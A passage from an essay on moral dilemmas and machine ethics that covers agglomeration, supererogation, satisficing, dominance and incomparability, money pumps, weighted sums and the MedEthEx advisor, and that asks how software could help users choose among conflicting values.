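Bernard Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, keeps the principle that "ought" implies "can" but rejects agglomeration, the principle that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. He argues that nobody who understands the student's situation thinks the student ought to do both things. The student thinks he ought to do *each*, and he can do each. Other practical words don't agglomerate either. Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both, and two courses of action may each be prudent when the combination is not. Williams admits that "ought" could differ from these words and that he has no decisive disproof of agglomeration, but he thinks we should drop it if doing so gives a more realistic picture of moral thought.

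Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees with Williams about dilemmas but finds this solution too crude. In an example he borrows from John Horty, Smith ought by law either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. Intuitively, he ought to perform alternative service, but deriving this in standard deontic logic requires agglomeration, which combines his two duties into one. Beirlaen therefore proposes that two duties combine only when the person can fulfil both. Smith can do so by performing alternative service without fighting, so his duties combine, unlike the student's.

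A programmer who adopted this rule would have to be careful about the software's other inferences. Suppose the program infers that if the student ought to fight, he ought to fight or shave his head, because anyone who fights does one or the other. He can fulfil this duty while staying with his mother, by shaving his head, so the rule combines it with his duty to stay. He then ought to stay and either fight or shave his head. Since he can't fight if he stays, he can fulfil the combined duty only by shaving his head. If the program also infers that he ought to do whatever his duties require in the circumstances, it will conclude that he ought to shave his head. The same reasoning would yield a duty to do almost anything compatible with staying. Beirlaen's version avoids the last step because it extends duties only to what follows from them by logic alone, and logic alone doesn't rule out both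 fighting and staying. Beirlaen leaves the detailed axioms to later work.

Williams also argues that choosing one duty doesn't mean deciding that the other didn't apply. It may seem to, because a person who asks what she ought to do can't use the answer "both". Williams thinks this objection confuses two uses of "ought", one for saying what to do and one for saying which duties you have. One friend might reply "you ought to do *a*" and give moral reasons, while another says that you ought to go to the pictures and give morality a rest. Both are answering the question of what to do. So software could advise the student to stay with his mother without denying that he also had a duty to fight.

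### Conflicting rules can be consistent

Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that a moral code can produce dilemmas without contradicting itself. She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. A code that forbids all blood sports and requires foxhunting fails this test. The student's duties pass it, because in a world without the invasion he could have fulfilled both.

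Consistent principles can still produce conflicting duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defence lawyer who must keep her client's confidences and must also tell the court if he commits perjury. Her duties are consistent because she could fulfil both in a possible world where clients never lie under oath, but her client has just done so. Similarly, a program could correctly find a user's principles consistent and later derive two instructions that the user can't carry out together.

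Marcus's definition also doesn't refute the derivation. It shows that the rules are consistent with each other, but the derivation reaches a contradiction by combining the duties they create with two further principles, agglomeration and "ought implies can." A defender of dilemmas still has to reject one of those two principles.

Many opponents want a theory to guide action as well as be consistent. A theory can fail to guide action by recommending incompatible actions or by recommending nothing. Thomas E. Hill calls failures of the second kind "gaps". But wanting guidance in every situation is not evidence that morality provides it.

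### Regret without a dilemma

Defenders of dilemmas often appeal to how people feel afterwards. According to the argument summarised in *Moral dilemmas* (Nair 2015), guilt is appropriate only if a person ought to have done otherwise, and after some difficult choices, guilt is appropriate whatever the person did. So in those cases, the person ought to have done otherwise, whatever they did.

Williams's example is Agamemnon, who killed his daughter so that his expedition could sail for Troy. Agamemnon may have been convinced that he did the better thing, but Williams thinks only a "glib moralist" would call him irrational for lying awake at night, "not because of a doubt, but because of a certainty". If Williams is right, Agamemnon could have chosen the best option and still failed in a duty, so a complete ranking of the options would not have saved him from doing wrong.

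Opponents such as McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, object that the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Guilt includes the belief that one has done wrong, but regret does not. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain while rightly believing that she did nothing wrong. The student should feel bad about leaving his mother, but anyone who insists that he should feel guilt, and not just regret, has already assumed that leaving was wrong.

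Williams has a partial answer to this. Distress at causing pain may not depend on any moral belief, but regret at having broken a promise must come from a moral thought. Ross would agree. He thought that someone who rightly breaks a trivial promise to help a person in need should make it up to the friend he let down. The moral thought could then be "I owe my friend something" rather than "I did wrong". Williams replies that Ross never explains how a claim can still have any force once another duty has overridden it.

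Guilt may also be appropriate when a person has done nothing wrong. The encyclopedia describes a careful driver, within the speed limit and with the right of way, who kills a boy whose sled slides under the car. The driver feels guilty although he did nothing wrong, and we would find it disturbing if he calmly said he had nothing to feel guilty about. Feelings of guilt are therefore weak evidence for dilemmas, since people can understandably feel guilty without having done wrong.

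Opponents usually explain Sophie's case by saying that she ought to save one child *or* the other, and fulfils this duty whichever she saves. This explanation is natural when a rescuer can reach only one of two drowning strangers, as few people think the rescuer does wrong by saving either. Defenders find it less convincing when each option requires a normally forbidden act, such as choosing a child to be killed. If the opponents are right, Sophie has two permissible options, whereas the defenders think she has none.

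### Better than duty requires

An action is obligatory if not doing it would be wrong. It is merely permissible if neither doing it nor leaving it undone would be wrong. Many philosophers also recognize supererogatory actions, which are better than duty requires, such as risking one's life to save a stranger. If such actions exist, several options can be permissible without being equally good.

The best action is better than every alternative, but it is required only if all the alternatives are wrong. To infer that an action is required because it is best, an advisor therefore needs the further premise that it is wrong to do less than the best.

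Satisficing is another way to reject that premise. The economist Herbert Simon used the word for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best, and the philosopher Michael Slote applied the idea to ethics. Suppose the daughter considers an arrangement good enough if it scores at least 3 on each of her values. The care home (A) fails because it scores 2 for autonomy, and occasional visits (D) fail because they score 2 for safety. She may choose either no change (B) or the live-in carer (C).

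If she lowers the standard to 2, all four options pass, including D, although B is better than D on every value. This illustrates a common objection to satisficing, that it can permit a worse option even when the better one would require no sacrifice from anyone. Supererogation is easier to defend, because the usual reason for not requiring the better action is that it would demand too much of the agent.

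If the daughter raises the standard to 4, no option passes, because B scores only 3 for safety and C only 3 for fairness. Whether she is then in a dilemma depends on what the standard represents. If it was only something she hoped for, she can lower it. But Lisa Tessman argues that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, meaning that no benefit can make up for violating them, and that such requirements can conflict. If a score of 4 marked such a requirement for each value, the daughter would do wrong whatever she chose. Alan Donagan, who also believed in absolute rules, would deny this. He thought each rule contains unstated conditions that account for its apparent exceptions.

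### The donation

Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a person who wants to be a utilitarian and is advised to give half of her income to charity. She intuitively considers giving that much supererogatory. She might come to see a substantial gift as a duty after all, but suppose she settles for giving a third of her income.

Her decision to give a third could mean several things. She may no longer believe that giving half is best, perhaps because she now gives her own projects more weight. She may believe that half is best but a third is enough. Or she may believe that she ought to give half and admit that she isn't going to. The difference matters because the advisor stores her revised criteria for later use. If it records that a third is best when she meant that a third is enough, it will rank more generous gifts below a third, even though she never believed they were worse.

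One revision that Giubilini and Savulescu suggest is "easy rescue" utilitarianism, which requires an agent to maximise utility only as long as the sacrifice to her is not too great. Suppose she can give nothing, a tenth, a third or half of her income. Larger gifts do more good, but giving more than a third would be too great a sacrifice.

When a donor can give nothing, a tenth, a third or half, a strict utilitarian advisor permits only half. An easy-rescue advisor requires at least a third and treats half as supererogatory, so it permits two options. A satisficing advisor that considers a tenth good enough permits three. All three advisors agree that larger gifts do more good.

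This is another problem for Giubilini and Savulescu's list, which ranks options by compliance. Giving a third and giving half both comply fully with the easy-rescue standard, so the list would show them as tied, even though giving half does more good. Ranking by goodness instead would separate them, but it would not show that she may stop at a third.

### The maximiser's reply

A maximising consequentialist thinks the easy-rescue and satisficing advisors describe morality incorrectly. On this view, an action is right only if no available alternative would have better consequences. Those consequences already include the donor's own loss, so if giving half still has the best consequences, letting her keep the extra money because of that loss would count it twice.

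The maximiser can also explain why giving half *seems* optional. Blaming people who give a third would probably discourage them, so we praise them instead. We may then mistakenly conclude that, because they don't deserve blame, they did nothing wrong.

Maximising also deals with conflicts between duties, since the utilitarian principle, roughly "maximize the Good", resolves every conflict within the theory (*Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, 2014). This would make a programmer's work easier, but it is weak evidence that the theory is true. The same work points out that a theory can be coherent in this sense without producing a moral judgement that anyone finds intuitively attractive.

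The reply implies that much of ordinary life is wrong. The donor who gives a third does wrong, and so does almost anyone who spends an evening at the cinema when they could have done more good elsewhere. Maximisers can accept this, but they can't claim that it follows from the ranking alone, since the other advisors accept the same ranking. Alastair Norcross, himself a consequentialist, avoids the problem by treating actions as better or worse and dropping the idea that morality demands any particular one.

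Even strict maximising doesn't always leave exactly one right action. Sophie may save either child if the consequences would be equally bad. If two options are incomparable and no other option is better than either, a maximiser may choose either one.

### What the advisor should report

An advisor whose verdicts are conditional on the user's principles doesn't have to settle whether genuine dilemmas exist. It can report that the user's principles require two incompatible actions, and distinguish that conflict from a case where the principles give no answer. For a user who rejects dilemmas, it would treat Sophie's case as one with several permissible options.

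| Permissible options | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Which requirement each option violates; which option is least bad, if any; what the user will owe to others afterwards | Sartre's student, if neither duty overrides the other |
| One | That this option is required, and why each alternative is wrong | Giving half, for a strict utilitarian |
| Several | All the permissible options; which is best, if any; that choosing another of them is not wrong | Giving a third or half, for an easy-rescue utilitarian |

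## If no option is best, how many are left and how can a machine pick?

A designer who gives up on a single best action can still aim for a set of options small enough to manage, a fallback that Liu and colleagues mention. In the care example, dominance removes only occasional visits (D) and leaves the care home (A), no change (B) and the live-in carer (C). Dominance may remove a larger share of the options when there are more than four, because each option then has more rivals that might dominate it.

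### The average number of survivors

Suppose there are *n* options scored on *d* values, with no ties. Suppose also that the scores on different values are independent, so that knowing how safe an option is gives no clue to how fair it is. Let E(*n*,*d*) be the average number of undominated options. With one value only the top option survives, so E(*n*,1) = 1. With more values,

E(*n*,*d*) = E(1,*d*−1)/1 + E(2,*d*−1)/2 + … + E(*n*,*d*−1)/*n*.

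To see why, we can rank the options by safety, safest first. No option after the *k*th can dominate it, because they are all less safe. The *k*−1 options before it are all safer, so it is undominated only if none of them also beats it on all the other *d*−1 values. On average, E(*k*,*d*−1) of the first *k* options are undominated on those values, and independence makes each of the *k* equally likely to be one of them. The *k*th option is therefore undominated with probability E(*k*,*d*−1)/*k*, and adding these probabilities for all the options gives the average number undominated.

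For two values the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which is about 2.9 for ten options. Putting the two-value results into the formula gives the three-value results, and so on.

| Options | One value | Two values | Three values | Four values | Five values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.2 | 14.3 | 27.9 | 43.9 |

So the daughter's three remaining options are about as many as chance would leave. As the list gets longer, dominance removes a larger share of the options, but the number left still grows. Adding values also raises that number quickly. W.D. Ross listed seven basic duties, and if an advisor scored ten options on all seven, about 9.4 would remain on average.

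Computer scientists have known this quantity for decades. Bentley, Kung and colleagues (1978) studied it in *On the average number of maxima in a set of vectors*, where "maxima" are the undominated members of a set. Hwang, Tsai and Chen (2011) give an exact formula in *Threshold phenomena in k-dominant skylines of random samples*, equivalent to the recursion above written as a single sum. For large *n*, they also give the approximation (log *n*)^(*d*−1)/(*d*−1)!, known since the 1960s, with natural logarithms. This approximation is too low for lists of ordinary length. For a hundred options and three values, it gives 10.6 instead of 14.3.

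These figures are upper limits on the number of options a user has to treat as unranked. A user's moral framework may rank some pairs that dominance does not, so a set of fourteen undominated options may include some that the user can compare.

### Values that pull against each other

Moral scores are unlikely to be independent. Few options remain if the same ones do well on every value, and many remain if gains on one value come with losses on another. *Aggregate Skyline Join Queries* (2012) describes the extremes for database records, where one record dominates all the others if scores are perfectly correlated and no record dominates any other if they are perfectly anti-correlated.

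Shang and Kitsuregawa (2013), in *Skyline Operator on Anti-correlated Distributions*, think that real data are more likely to be anti-correlated than independent. For example, hotels with good quality and an attractive location usually have a high price. They model this by starting with independent scores and removing implausibly good combinations, such as a cheap hotel on the beach. Their formulas for the mildest version leave about 17 options out of 100 with two values and 46 with three, compared with 5.2 and 14.3 when scores are independent, while the most severe version leaves all 100.

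The care options look more like hotels than like random draws, because safety and autonomy are negatively correlated in the daughter's table (about −0.8). The table has only four invented rows, so it proves nothing about real cases, but there is a general reason to expect the same pattern there. People don't agonise over an arrangement that is excellent in every way or consider one that is terrible in every way, so the options they bring to an advisor are mostly trade-offs.

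*The Pareto Secretary Problem* (Cristi, Kong and Zhang, 2026) shows that when scores follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve in several dimensions), the number of survivors in very long lists still grows like (log *n*)^(*d*−1) under any fixed correlation short of an exact dependence between the values. The correlation changes only the constant that multiplies this rate. At a given list length, though, that constant can make a large difference to how many survivors someone has to read through.

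The differences are much larger when the options are combinations of smaller choices. *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* (Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues, 2012) uses artificial problems with eighteen yes-or-no choices, giving 262,144 possible solutions. Changing the correlation between the objectives changed the number of undominated solutions by several orders of magnitude. *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (2012) counts solutions that no neighbouring solution dominates, which is a looser test. For one setting with two objectives, the average number of these solutions was 672 at a correlation of 0.9 and 82,093 at −0.9.

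A designer might try to shorten the list by making options easier to beat. Hwang and colleagues analyse a rule under which one option beats another if, on a chosen number of the values, it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. If two values out of three are enough, only B survives in the care example, because it is ahead of both A and C on autonomy and fairness. But the rule ignores B's shortfall in safety, where it is six points below A and four below C, and would ignore a shortfall of any size.

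The rule can also eliminate every option. Suppose three care homes score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on the three values. The first home beats the second on two values, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. Hwang and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of values, the expected number of survivors under any such partial rule tends to zero as the list of options grows. The result holds both for independent scores and in a model with negative correlation. The full dominance test has the opposite fault, since its expected number of survivors grows without limit.

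### Can the advisor find them?

An advisor can compare a hundred options on three values almost instantly, since there are only 4,950 pairs. The task is harder when nobody has listed the options. The daughter's "live-in carer", for example, combines decisions about nights, meals, grab rails, alarms and who visits on Sundays, and each decision affects how well the others work.

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, explains the problem with a salad bar. If the taste of a salad were just the sum of its ingredients' tastes, a diner could take every ingredient with a positive score, which means looking at each one once. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may both be delicious and still be disgusting together. A diner who wants to be certain of the best salad, and can only find out how a combination tastes by imagining it, has to consider every combination. With 30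 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 possible salads, or about 34 years' work at one a second. At a billion salads a second, 50 ingredients take 13 days and 60 take about 37 years. (Stenseke's text has 37 *billion* years for the last figure, which is a slip.)

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Exhaustive search is slower than this because the number of salads doubles with each new ingredient. Stenseke classifies the salad problem as NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. According to a widely believed conjecture, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

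Stenseke then looks at the problems a machine would have to solve to follow moral theories, such as choosing among plans of action, working out causes, anticipating other agents, applying general rules and learning from examples. Most are intractable, and some are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve them. He concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

This counts against the claim that an advisor can find the best action, but not against the claim that there is one, because the example assumes that the salad bar has a best salad.

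The result also concerns the worst case. It rules out a method that is both exact and fast for every input, but it doesn't imply that ordinary inputs are hard. The daughter's four options are easy to search, and so are many larger problems in which most of the parts don't interact, because the software can settle those parts separately. Stenseke notes that a diner with cooking experience can quickly make a nearly perfect salad. The result should worry a designer who has promised that the advice will always be optimal, or one whose machine must act in seconds, such as the self-driving ambulance Stenseke mentions. A designer who has promised to help with common decisions has less reason to worry, though someone would still have to test how often those decisions resemble the bad cases.

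When a problem has no fast exact solution, the usual response is to approximate. Many such problems have fast algorithms that guarantee a result within a fixed margin of the best one. But a guarantee such as "within five per cent of the best" requires measuring results on a single scale. A pluralist who denies that safety and autonomy have a common unit can't use that guarantee without first supplying such a unit.

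Looking for undominated options instead of the best one helps in some ways, but listing them all may be out of reach. Verel and colleagues point out that in most combinatorial problems the number of undominated solutions grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For many such problems, deciding whether a given solution is undominated is also NP-complete, roughly as hard as the salad problem, even when it would be easy to optimise any one value alone. Finding a single undominated option can be far easier than listing them all.

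Finding an undominated option can be easier than finding the best one when options arrive one at a time. In the classical secretary problem, an employer sees candidates in random order and must accept or reject each on the spot. Cristi and colleagues report that the chance of picking the single best candidate from a long sequence is at most about 37 per cent if the employer can only rank those seen so far, and 58 per cent if the employer sees numerical scores and knows their distribution. If the employer wants only an undominated candidate, and the criteria are independent, the chance approaches certainty as the number of candidates grows. A simple rule achieves this: reject a suitable number of candidates, then take the next one that no earlier candidate dominates. A daughter ringing care homes whose vacancies last a day could follow this rule. However, Cristi and colleagues also construct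 a distribution in which the extra criteria don't help and the limit is again 58 per cent.

### Maximising without optimising

Whether a machine can justify choosing an undominated option depends on whether it needs what Amartya Sen calls an optimal option, which is at least as good as every alternative, or only a maximal one, which no alternative beats. If A and C are incomparable and are the only options, neither is optimal, so an optimiser has no justified choice. A maximiser may take either, because both are maximal. Sen's distinction therefore allows a machine to act without treating the option it chooses as the best.

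This is harder to accept if, as Ruth Chang holds, only a positive relation between options can justify a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nien-hê Hsieh replies that someone who thinks comparisons justify choices has no reason to reject maximising.

Maximising can leave many options, so Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test. As the encyclopedia describes it, an option is admissible only if it is best on at least one relevant consideration. If the considerations are the daughter's three values, the care home passes because it is safest, and making no change passes because it is best for autonomy and fairness, but the live-in carer fails. Without ties, each value can admit only one option, so a hundred options scored on three values would leave at most three, compared with an average of fourteen under maximising.

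A drawback of Levi's test is that it excludes compromises. The live-in carer is second on safety and joint second on autonomy, and many families would see that as a point in its favour. Levi thinks it unjustified to choose an option that is second worst in every relevant respect. This is plausible for a poor compromise, but less so for one that is only slightly behind the best option on each value.

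### Drawing lots, keeping a default or asking someone

Joseph Raz thinks that when reasons leave several options eligible, a person chooses among them by an exercise of will. Donald Regan objects that a choice made without adequate reason is something that happens to the person, not something they do. Whichever of them is right about people, a programmer has to give the machine some procedure for choosing.

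A lottery favours nobody. If a rescue robot can reach only one of two drowning strangers, choosing at random gives each an equal chance. A lottery is less attractive for the daughter. Suppose the software finds five almost identical care homes and one live-in carer, none dominating another. An equal lottery over the six picks a care home five times out of six, only because the area has many care homes. The programmer could group similar options first, but then the odds would depend on the grouping. A lottery also gives up the consistency that Giubilini and Savulescu wanted from their advisor, since two users with the same principles and the same facts could receive different advice.

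A fixed default restores consistency. The software might always choose the safest undominated option, which would be the care home. But this treats safety as what Chang calls a trumping value, where no amount of the lesser value can outrank any instance of the greater. Someone might say, for example, that no amount of chocolate outranks being able to use one's limbs. Hardly anyone thinks safety trumps autonomy in this way, and this default would push every family using the software in the same direction. A default of leaving things as they are, which selects B, is easier to defend where mistakes are hard to undo, but it still favours whoever is comfortable with the present arrangement.

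Asking a person avoids both problems when there is time and someone suitable to ask. It is the obvious choice for an advisor, whose user makes the decision anyway. But there is no time to ask in the ambulance case, and in the family case someone has to decide whether to ask the daughter or her father. The person asked may also find that no option is best. A sensible system would probably ask when it can, use a default when it can't, and hold a lottery when several people have equal claims.

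### The money pump

A machine that may pick either of two incomparable options can also end up worse off over a series of choices, even if each choice is permissible.

Suppose the care home has offered the daughter A+, which is the same as A but ten pounds a month cheaper. She has handed the booking to software that accepts or declines exchanges for her.

1. The software holds A+. An agency offers C in exchange. Neither is better, so the software may accept, and it does.
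2. The home then offers A, at the original price, in exchange for C. Neither of these is better either, so the software may accept again.
3. The father is now due to move into the care home he could have had for ten pounds less.

If the home offered to restore the discount for a small fee, the software would have reason to pay, and the cycle could repeat. Philosophers call this a money pump.

The loss isn't inevitable, since the software could have declined either offer. If it decides each exchange by a fair coin toss, it ends with A one time in four. Software that keeps what it has unless offered something better avoids this pump, and so does software that always takes the safest option and uses price to choose between equally safe ones. The pump also depends on the machine not having both offers in advance. A machine given both could compare the A it would end up with by accepting them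 to the A+ it already has, and decline.

Some philosophers doubt that such sequences are a serious problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who gives up a legal career for a musical one and later takes up a slightly worse legal career. John Broome thinks this isn't puzzling if she has repudiated her earlier choice. Hsieh argues that constant switching is close to choosing nothing, and that a career succeeds only with commitment. Similarly, the father would suffer from being moved back and forth. These replies depend on the options being long commitments, so they would not help software that exchanges bookings in seconds, before anyone has moved.

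### Letting earlier choices constrain later ones

A simple repair is to have the machine remember which options it has given up and forbid it to accept anything worse than one of them. Once the machine has exchanged A+ for C, it may not take A, because A is worse than A+. It can finish with A+ or C, and neither is worse than what it started with. This rule doesn't require the machine to rank A+ against C.

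The objection is that the past seems irrelevant. Two daughters might have the same values and the same kind of father. Each holds a booking for C and is offered A at the same price, but only one of them used to have A+. The rule forbids her to accept A and permits the other to accept it, though their present options are the same and refusing A won't bring A+ back. A seller could also exploit the rule to stop the machine from choosing a rival's option, by first offering a slightly better version of that option, hoping the machine turns it down, and then withdrawing it.

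Still, the objection seems weaker than it first appears. The first daughter can follow her policy without thinking that A has become a worse home. The policy protects her over a series of choices, and she loses little by following it because C was never worse than A. But applying it mechanically would be a mistake once the facts have changed, for example if her father's health declines and safety comes to matter more. The machine should then compare the options again as they now stand, including those it gave up.

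Chang offers a different solution for options that are on a par. She distinguishes reasons that the facts give us from reasons that we create by committing ourselves. When the given reasons don't settle the choice, a person can commit to the live-in carer, which gives them a new reason to stay with that choice. This is a two-step model, in which the given reasons narrow the options and something else, here a commitment, settles the choice among those left.

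Anders Herlitz objects that two-step models violate a plausible condition called Basic Contraction Consistency. Conditions of this kind require that a proper choice from a long list remain one when other options drop off the list. In the care example, suppose the software first removes dominated options and then lets the father's sister choose among the rest. She likes occasional visits (D) best, then the live-in carer (C), then no change (B), and the care home least. On the full list, B dominates D, so the software removes D and she chooses C. But if B becomes unavailable, D is no longer dominated and she chooses it instead of C, even though C is still available.

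The same procedure produces a money pump that is harder to escape than the daughter's. The sister trades C for D, because neither dominates the other and she prefers D. The software then trades D for B, because B is better on every value, and the sister trades B for C. The procedure requires all three exchanges, so the family could pay a small fee each time and end up with the carer they started with. Herlitz thinks further formal conditions on the second step might prevent such cycles. The memory rule would stop this one at the last exchange, because having the live-in carer after paying three fees is worse than the option they gave up, which was the same carer with no fees.

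### When the machine must gamble

Uncertainty about outcomes creates another problem, which Caspar Hare introduced in 2010. Suppose the daughter has to sign with one of two agencies. A coin toss has decided which agency has the place in the care home and which has the live-in carer, and she can't find out the result before signing. The first agency takes ten pounds a month off the bill whichever it offers.

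| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First agency | A+ (care home, discounted) | C+ (live-in carer, discounted) |
| Second agency | C (live-in carer) | A (care home) |

Hare argues that she should "take the sugar" (the discount), because each agency gives her an even chance of the care home and an even chance of the carer, and the first is cheaper. Yet if the coin landed heads, she would be comparing A+ with C, and if it landed tails, C+ with A. In neither case is one option better than the other. So she already knows that, once she learned the result, she would not prefer what the first agency had given her.

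Wlodek Rabinowicz argues that one action can be better than another even when their outcomes are on a par, while Miriam Schoenfield, Ryan Doody and others reject Hare's conclusion. An advisor that calculates expected utility avoids the problem because it assigns every outcome a number. An advisor that leaves A and C unranked needs a further rule. If it compares the overall prospects, it will recommend the first agency. If it compares outcomes separately for heads and for tails, and recommends an action only when that action does at least as well in both cases, it will recommend neither agency.

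## Can weights or learned rules single out one action?

An advisor that gave every care arrangement a single number could avoid the money pump and choose between the two agencies. The most common way to get such a number is a weighted sum. The software multiplies each value's score by a weight for how much that value counts, then adds the results. It picks the option with the highest total, so there is always one answer unless options tie for first place.

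Someone has to supply the weights. In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) proposed software that advises each user based on the user's own moral values. According to Liu and colleagues, the user ranks or weights a list of values that comes with the program. Savulescu and Maslen were responding to the objection that moral enhancement is bound to fail because people can't agree on a single account of right action. They argue that tailored advice preserves the pluralism of moral values and makes users more autonomous by helping them overcome their psychological limitations.

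Letting users set their own weights handles disagreement between people well, since two users can enter different weights and get different advice. It helps less when a single user's values conflict. Once she has entered her weights, the program trades safety against autonomy at a fixed rate, as if both were amounts of the same thing.

### Six sets of weights

In the care example, the scores for safety, autonomy and fairness are 9, 2 and 7 for the care home (A); 3, 9 and 8 for no change (B); 7, 8 and 3 for the live-in carer (C); and 2, 8 and 7 for occasional visits (D). Each row below applies a different set of weights to those scores.

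| Safety | Autonomy | Fairness | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6.00 | 6.67 | 6.00 | 5.67 | B |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6.75 | 5.75 | 6.25 | 4.75 | A |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 5.65 | 6.20 | 7.05 | 5.20 | C |
| 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 6.31 | 6.16 | 6.27 | 5.16 | A |
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 6.20 | 6.32 | 6.20 | 5.32 | B |
| 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 6.19 | 6.23 | 6.33 | 5.23 | C |

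With equal weights, B scores highest. A scores highest if safety counts for half the total, and C does if safety and autonomy count for 0.45 each. The facts about falls, fees and the father's wishes are the same in each case, so the changes in the result come from the weights. D never scores highest, because B scores higher than D on every value.

The last three rows are more worrying for a designer because each weight varies by at most 0.03 across them, yet A, B and C each win once. All three rows also put safety first, autonomy second and fairness third. So the software would not have enough information to choose if a daughter only ranked her values, or even if she said that safety counts for about forty per cent and autonomy for about a third. Few people could justify 0.42 rather than 0.40 as the true weight of their father's safety.

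If every combination of weights were equally likely, B would win about 51 per cent of the time, A 34 per cent and C 15 per cent. This is only weak support for B, because people do not choose their values at random.

A weight also has no meaning until someone fixes the scale. Suppose the daughter scores safety out of 20 instead of 10, doubling every number in that column, and still weights all three values equally. The totals are then 27 for A, 23 for B and 25 for C, so A, the care home, wins instead of B, even though her views haven't changed. To enter a meaningful weight, she would have to think about particular exchanges, such as how much extra cost to the family would be worth raising her father's safety from 3 to 7, which is the question she hoped the advisor would help her with.

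### A compromise that no weights choose

Suppose there are two values and three options, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None dominates another. Let *w* be the weight on the first value and 1 − *w* the weight on the second. The totals are 10*w*, 10 − 10*w* and 4. The first two totals add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The compromise, (4, 4), therefore loses under every set of weights.

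The same thing could happen to the live-in carer. If C scored 6, 5 and 3 instead of 7, 8 and 3, it would still be undominated, because it would be safer than B and better for autonomy than A. But the average of A and B is 6, 5.5 and 7.5, which is at least as good as C in every column. Whatever the weights, A or B would have a higher total than C. Isaac Levi's test, which admits only options that are best on some value, excluded C even with its original scores. Weighted sums exclude fewer compromises than Levi's test, but they still exclude some that no one decided to rule out.

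This happens because a weighted sum exchanges values at a constant rate. It treats a loss of autonomy from 10 to 9 as just as serious as a loss from 1 to 0. Many people would disagree, because they think someone with almost no control over his life loses more from a further restriction. A designer can allow for this by taking the square root of each score before adding, so that points at the low end of the scale count for more. With equal weights, the two extremes then total about 3.2 each and the compromise totals 4.

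The designer now has to choose a curve for each value as well as a weight. A user who struggles to say whether safety should count for 0.40 or 0.42 is unlikely to know whether its score should be square-rooted. There may also be nothing to correct, because someone who thinks the values trade off at a constant rate will say that (4, 4) should lose.

### Priority orders and thresholds

A strict priority order needs no weights. The software compares options on the most important value and uses the next one only to break ties. If the daughter puts safety first, the software chooses A, and if she puts autonomy or fairness first, it chooses B. It cannot choose C under any order, because C is not the best on any value.

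The drawback of a priority order is that the smallest difference on the first value outweighs every difference on the others. If another care home scored 9.01 for safety and 0 for everything else, a safety-first order would rank it above A. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, a priority order gives the same results as a weighted sum with the extreme weights of 121, 11 and 1.

Thresholds soften this, since the daughter can require a minimum level of safety and then choose the remaining option that is best for autonomy. With a minimum of 3, only D is excluded and she chooses B. With a minimum of 5, A and C remain and she chooses C. With a minimum of 8, only A remains. Thresholds are easier to state than weights, and some correspond to real limits, such as a doctor's view that the father can't safely be alone at night. But here the choice of threshold determines the answer, just as the choice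 of weights did, and a threshold can exclude an option that falls short by a hundredth of a point.

*A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* discusses the maximin rule for decisions under uncertainty, which selects the act whose worst possible outcome is best. We can adapt it to values by choosing the option whose lowest score is highest. The adapted rule selects the compromise (4, 4) over both extremes, but in the care example B and C tie with a lowest score of 3. The economist John Harsanyi objected that the original rule lets unfavourable outcomes determine the choice, however unlikely they are. The adapted rule has a similar fault, since it ranks (4, 4) above (3, 10).

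### Learning a rule from ethicists

A designer could have software work out a rule from verdicts people already accept, instead of asking for weights. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, tried this after writing a utilitarian program called JEREMY. A JEREMY user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant each action will be for each person, from −2 to 2, and how likely that is. For each action, the program multiplies the two estimates for each person and adds up the results. This gives a single answer unless actions tie. But Anderson, Anderson and Armen think no theory with a single absolute principle captures how obligations conflict. They prefer Ross's theory, which has several duties, and set out to supply the decision procedure it lacked.

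Their next program, MedEthEx, deals with dilemmas in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended. The worker can either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Each action gets a whole-number score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. Accepting a refusal scores +2 for autonomy if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't, for example because the patient is misinformed. Trying again scores −1.

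These scores allow 18 possible cases, and the researchers trained the program on four of them. They took the correct answers from the work of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from Susan Anderson, whose views they say reflect a general consensus. Each number below is the score for accepting minus the score for trying again.

| The patient refuses | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Correct action |
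|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | −4 | −4 | +3 | Accept |
| Medicine for mild relief of a virus, because of false rumours | 0 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he denies he has cancer | −2 | −2 | +2 | Try again |
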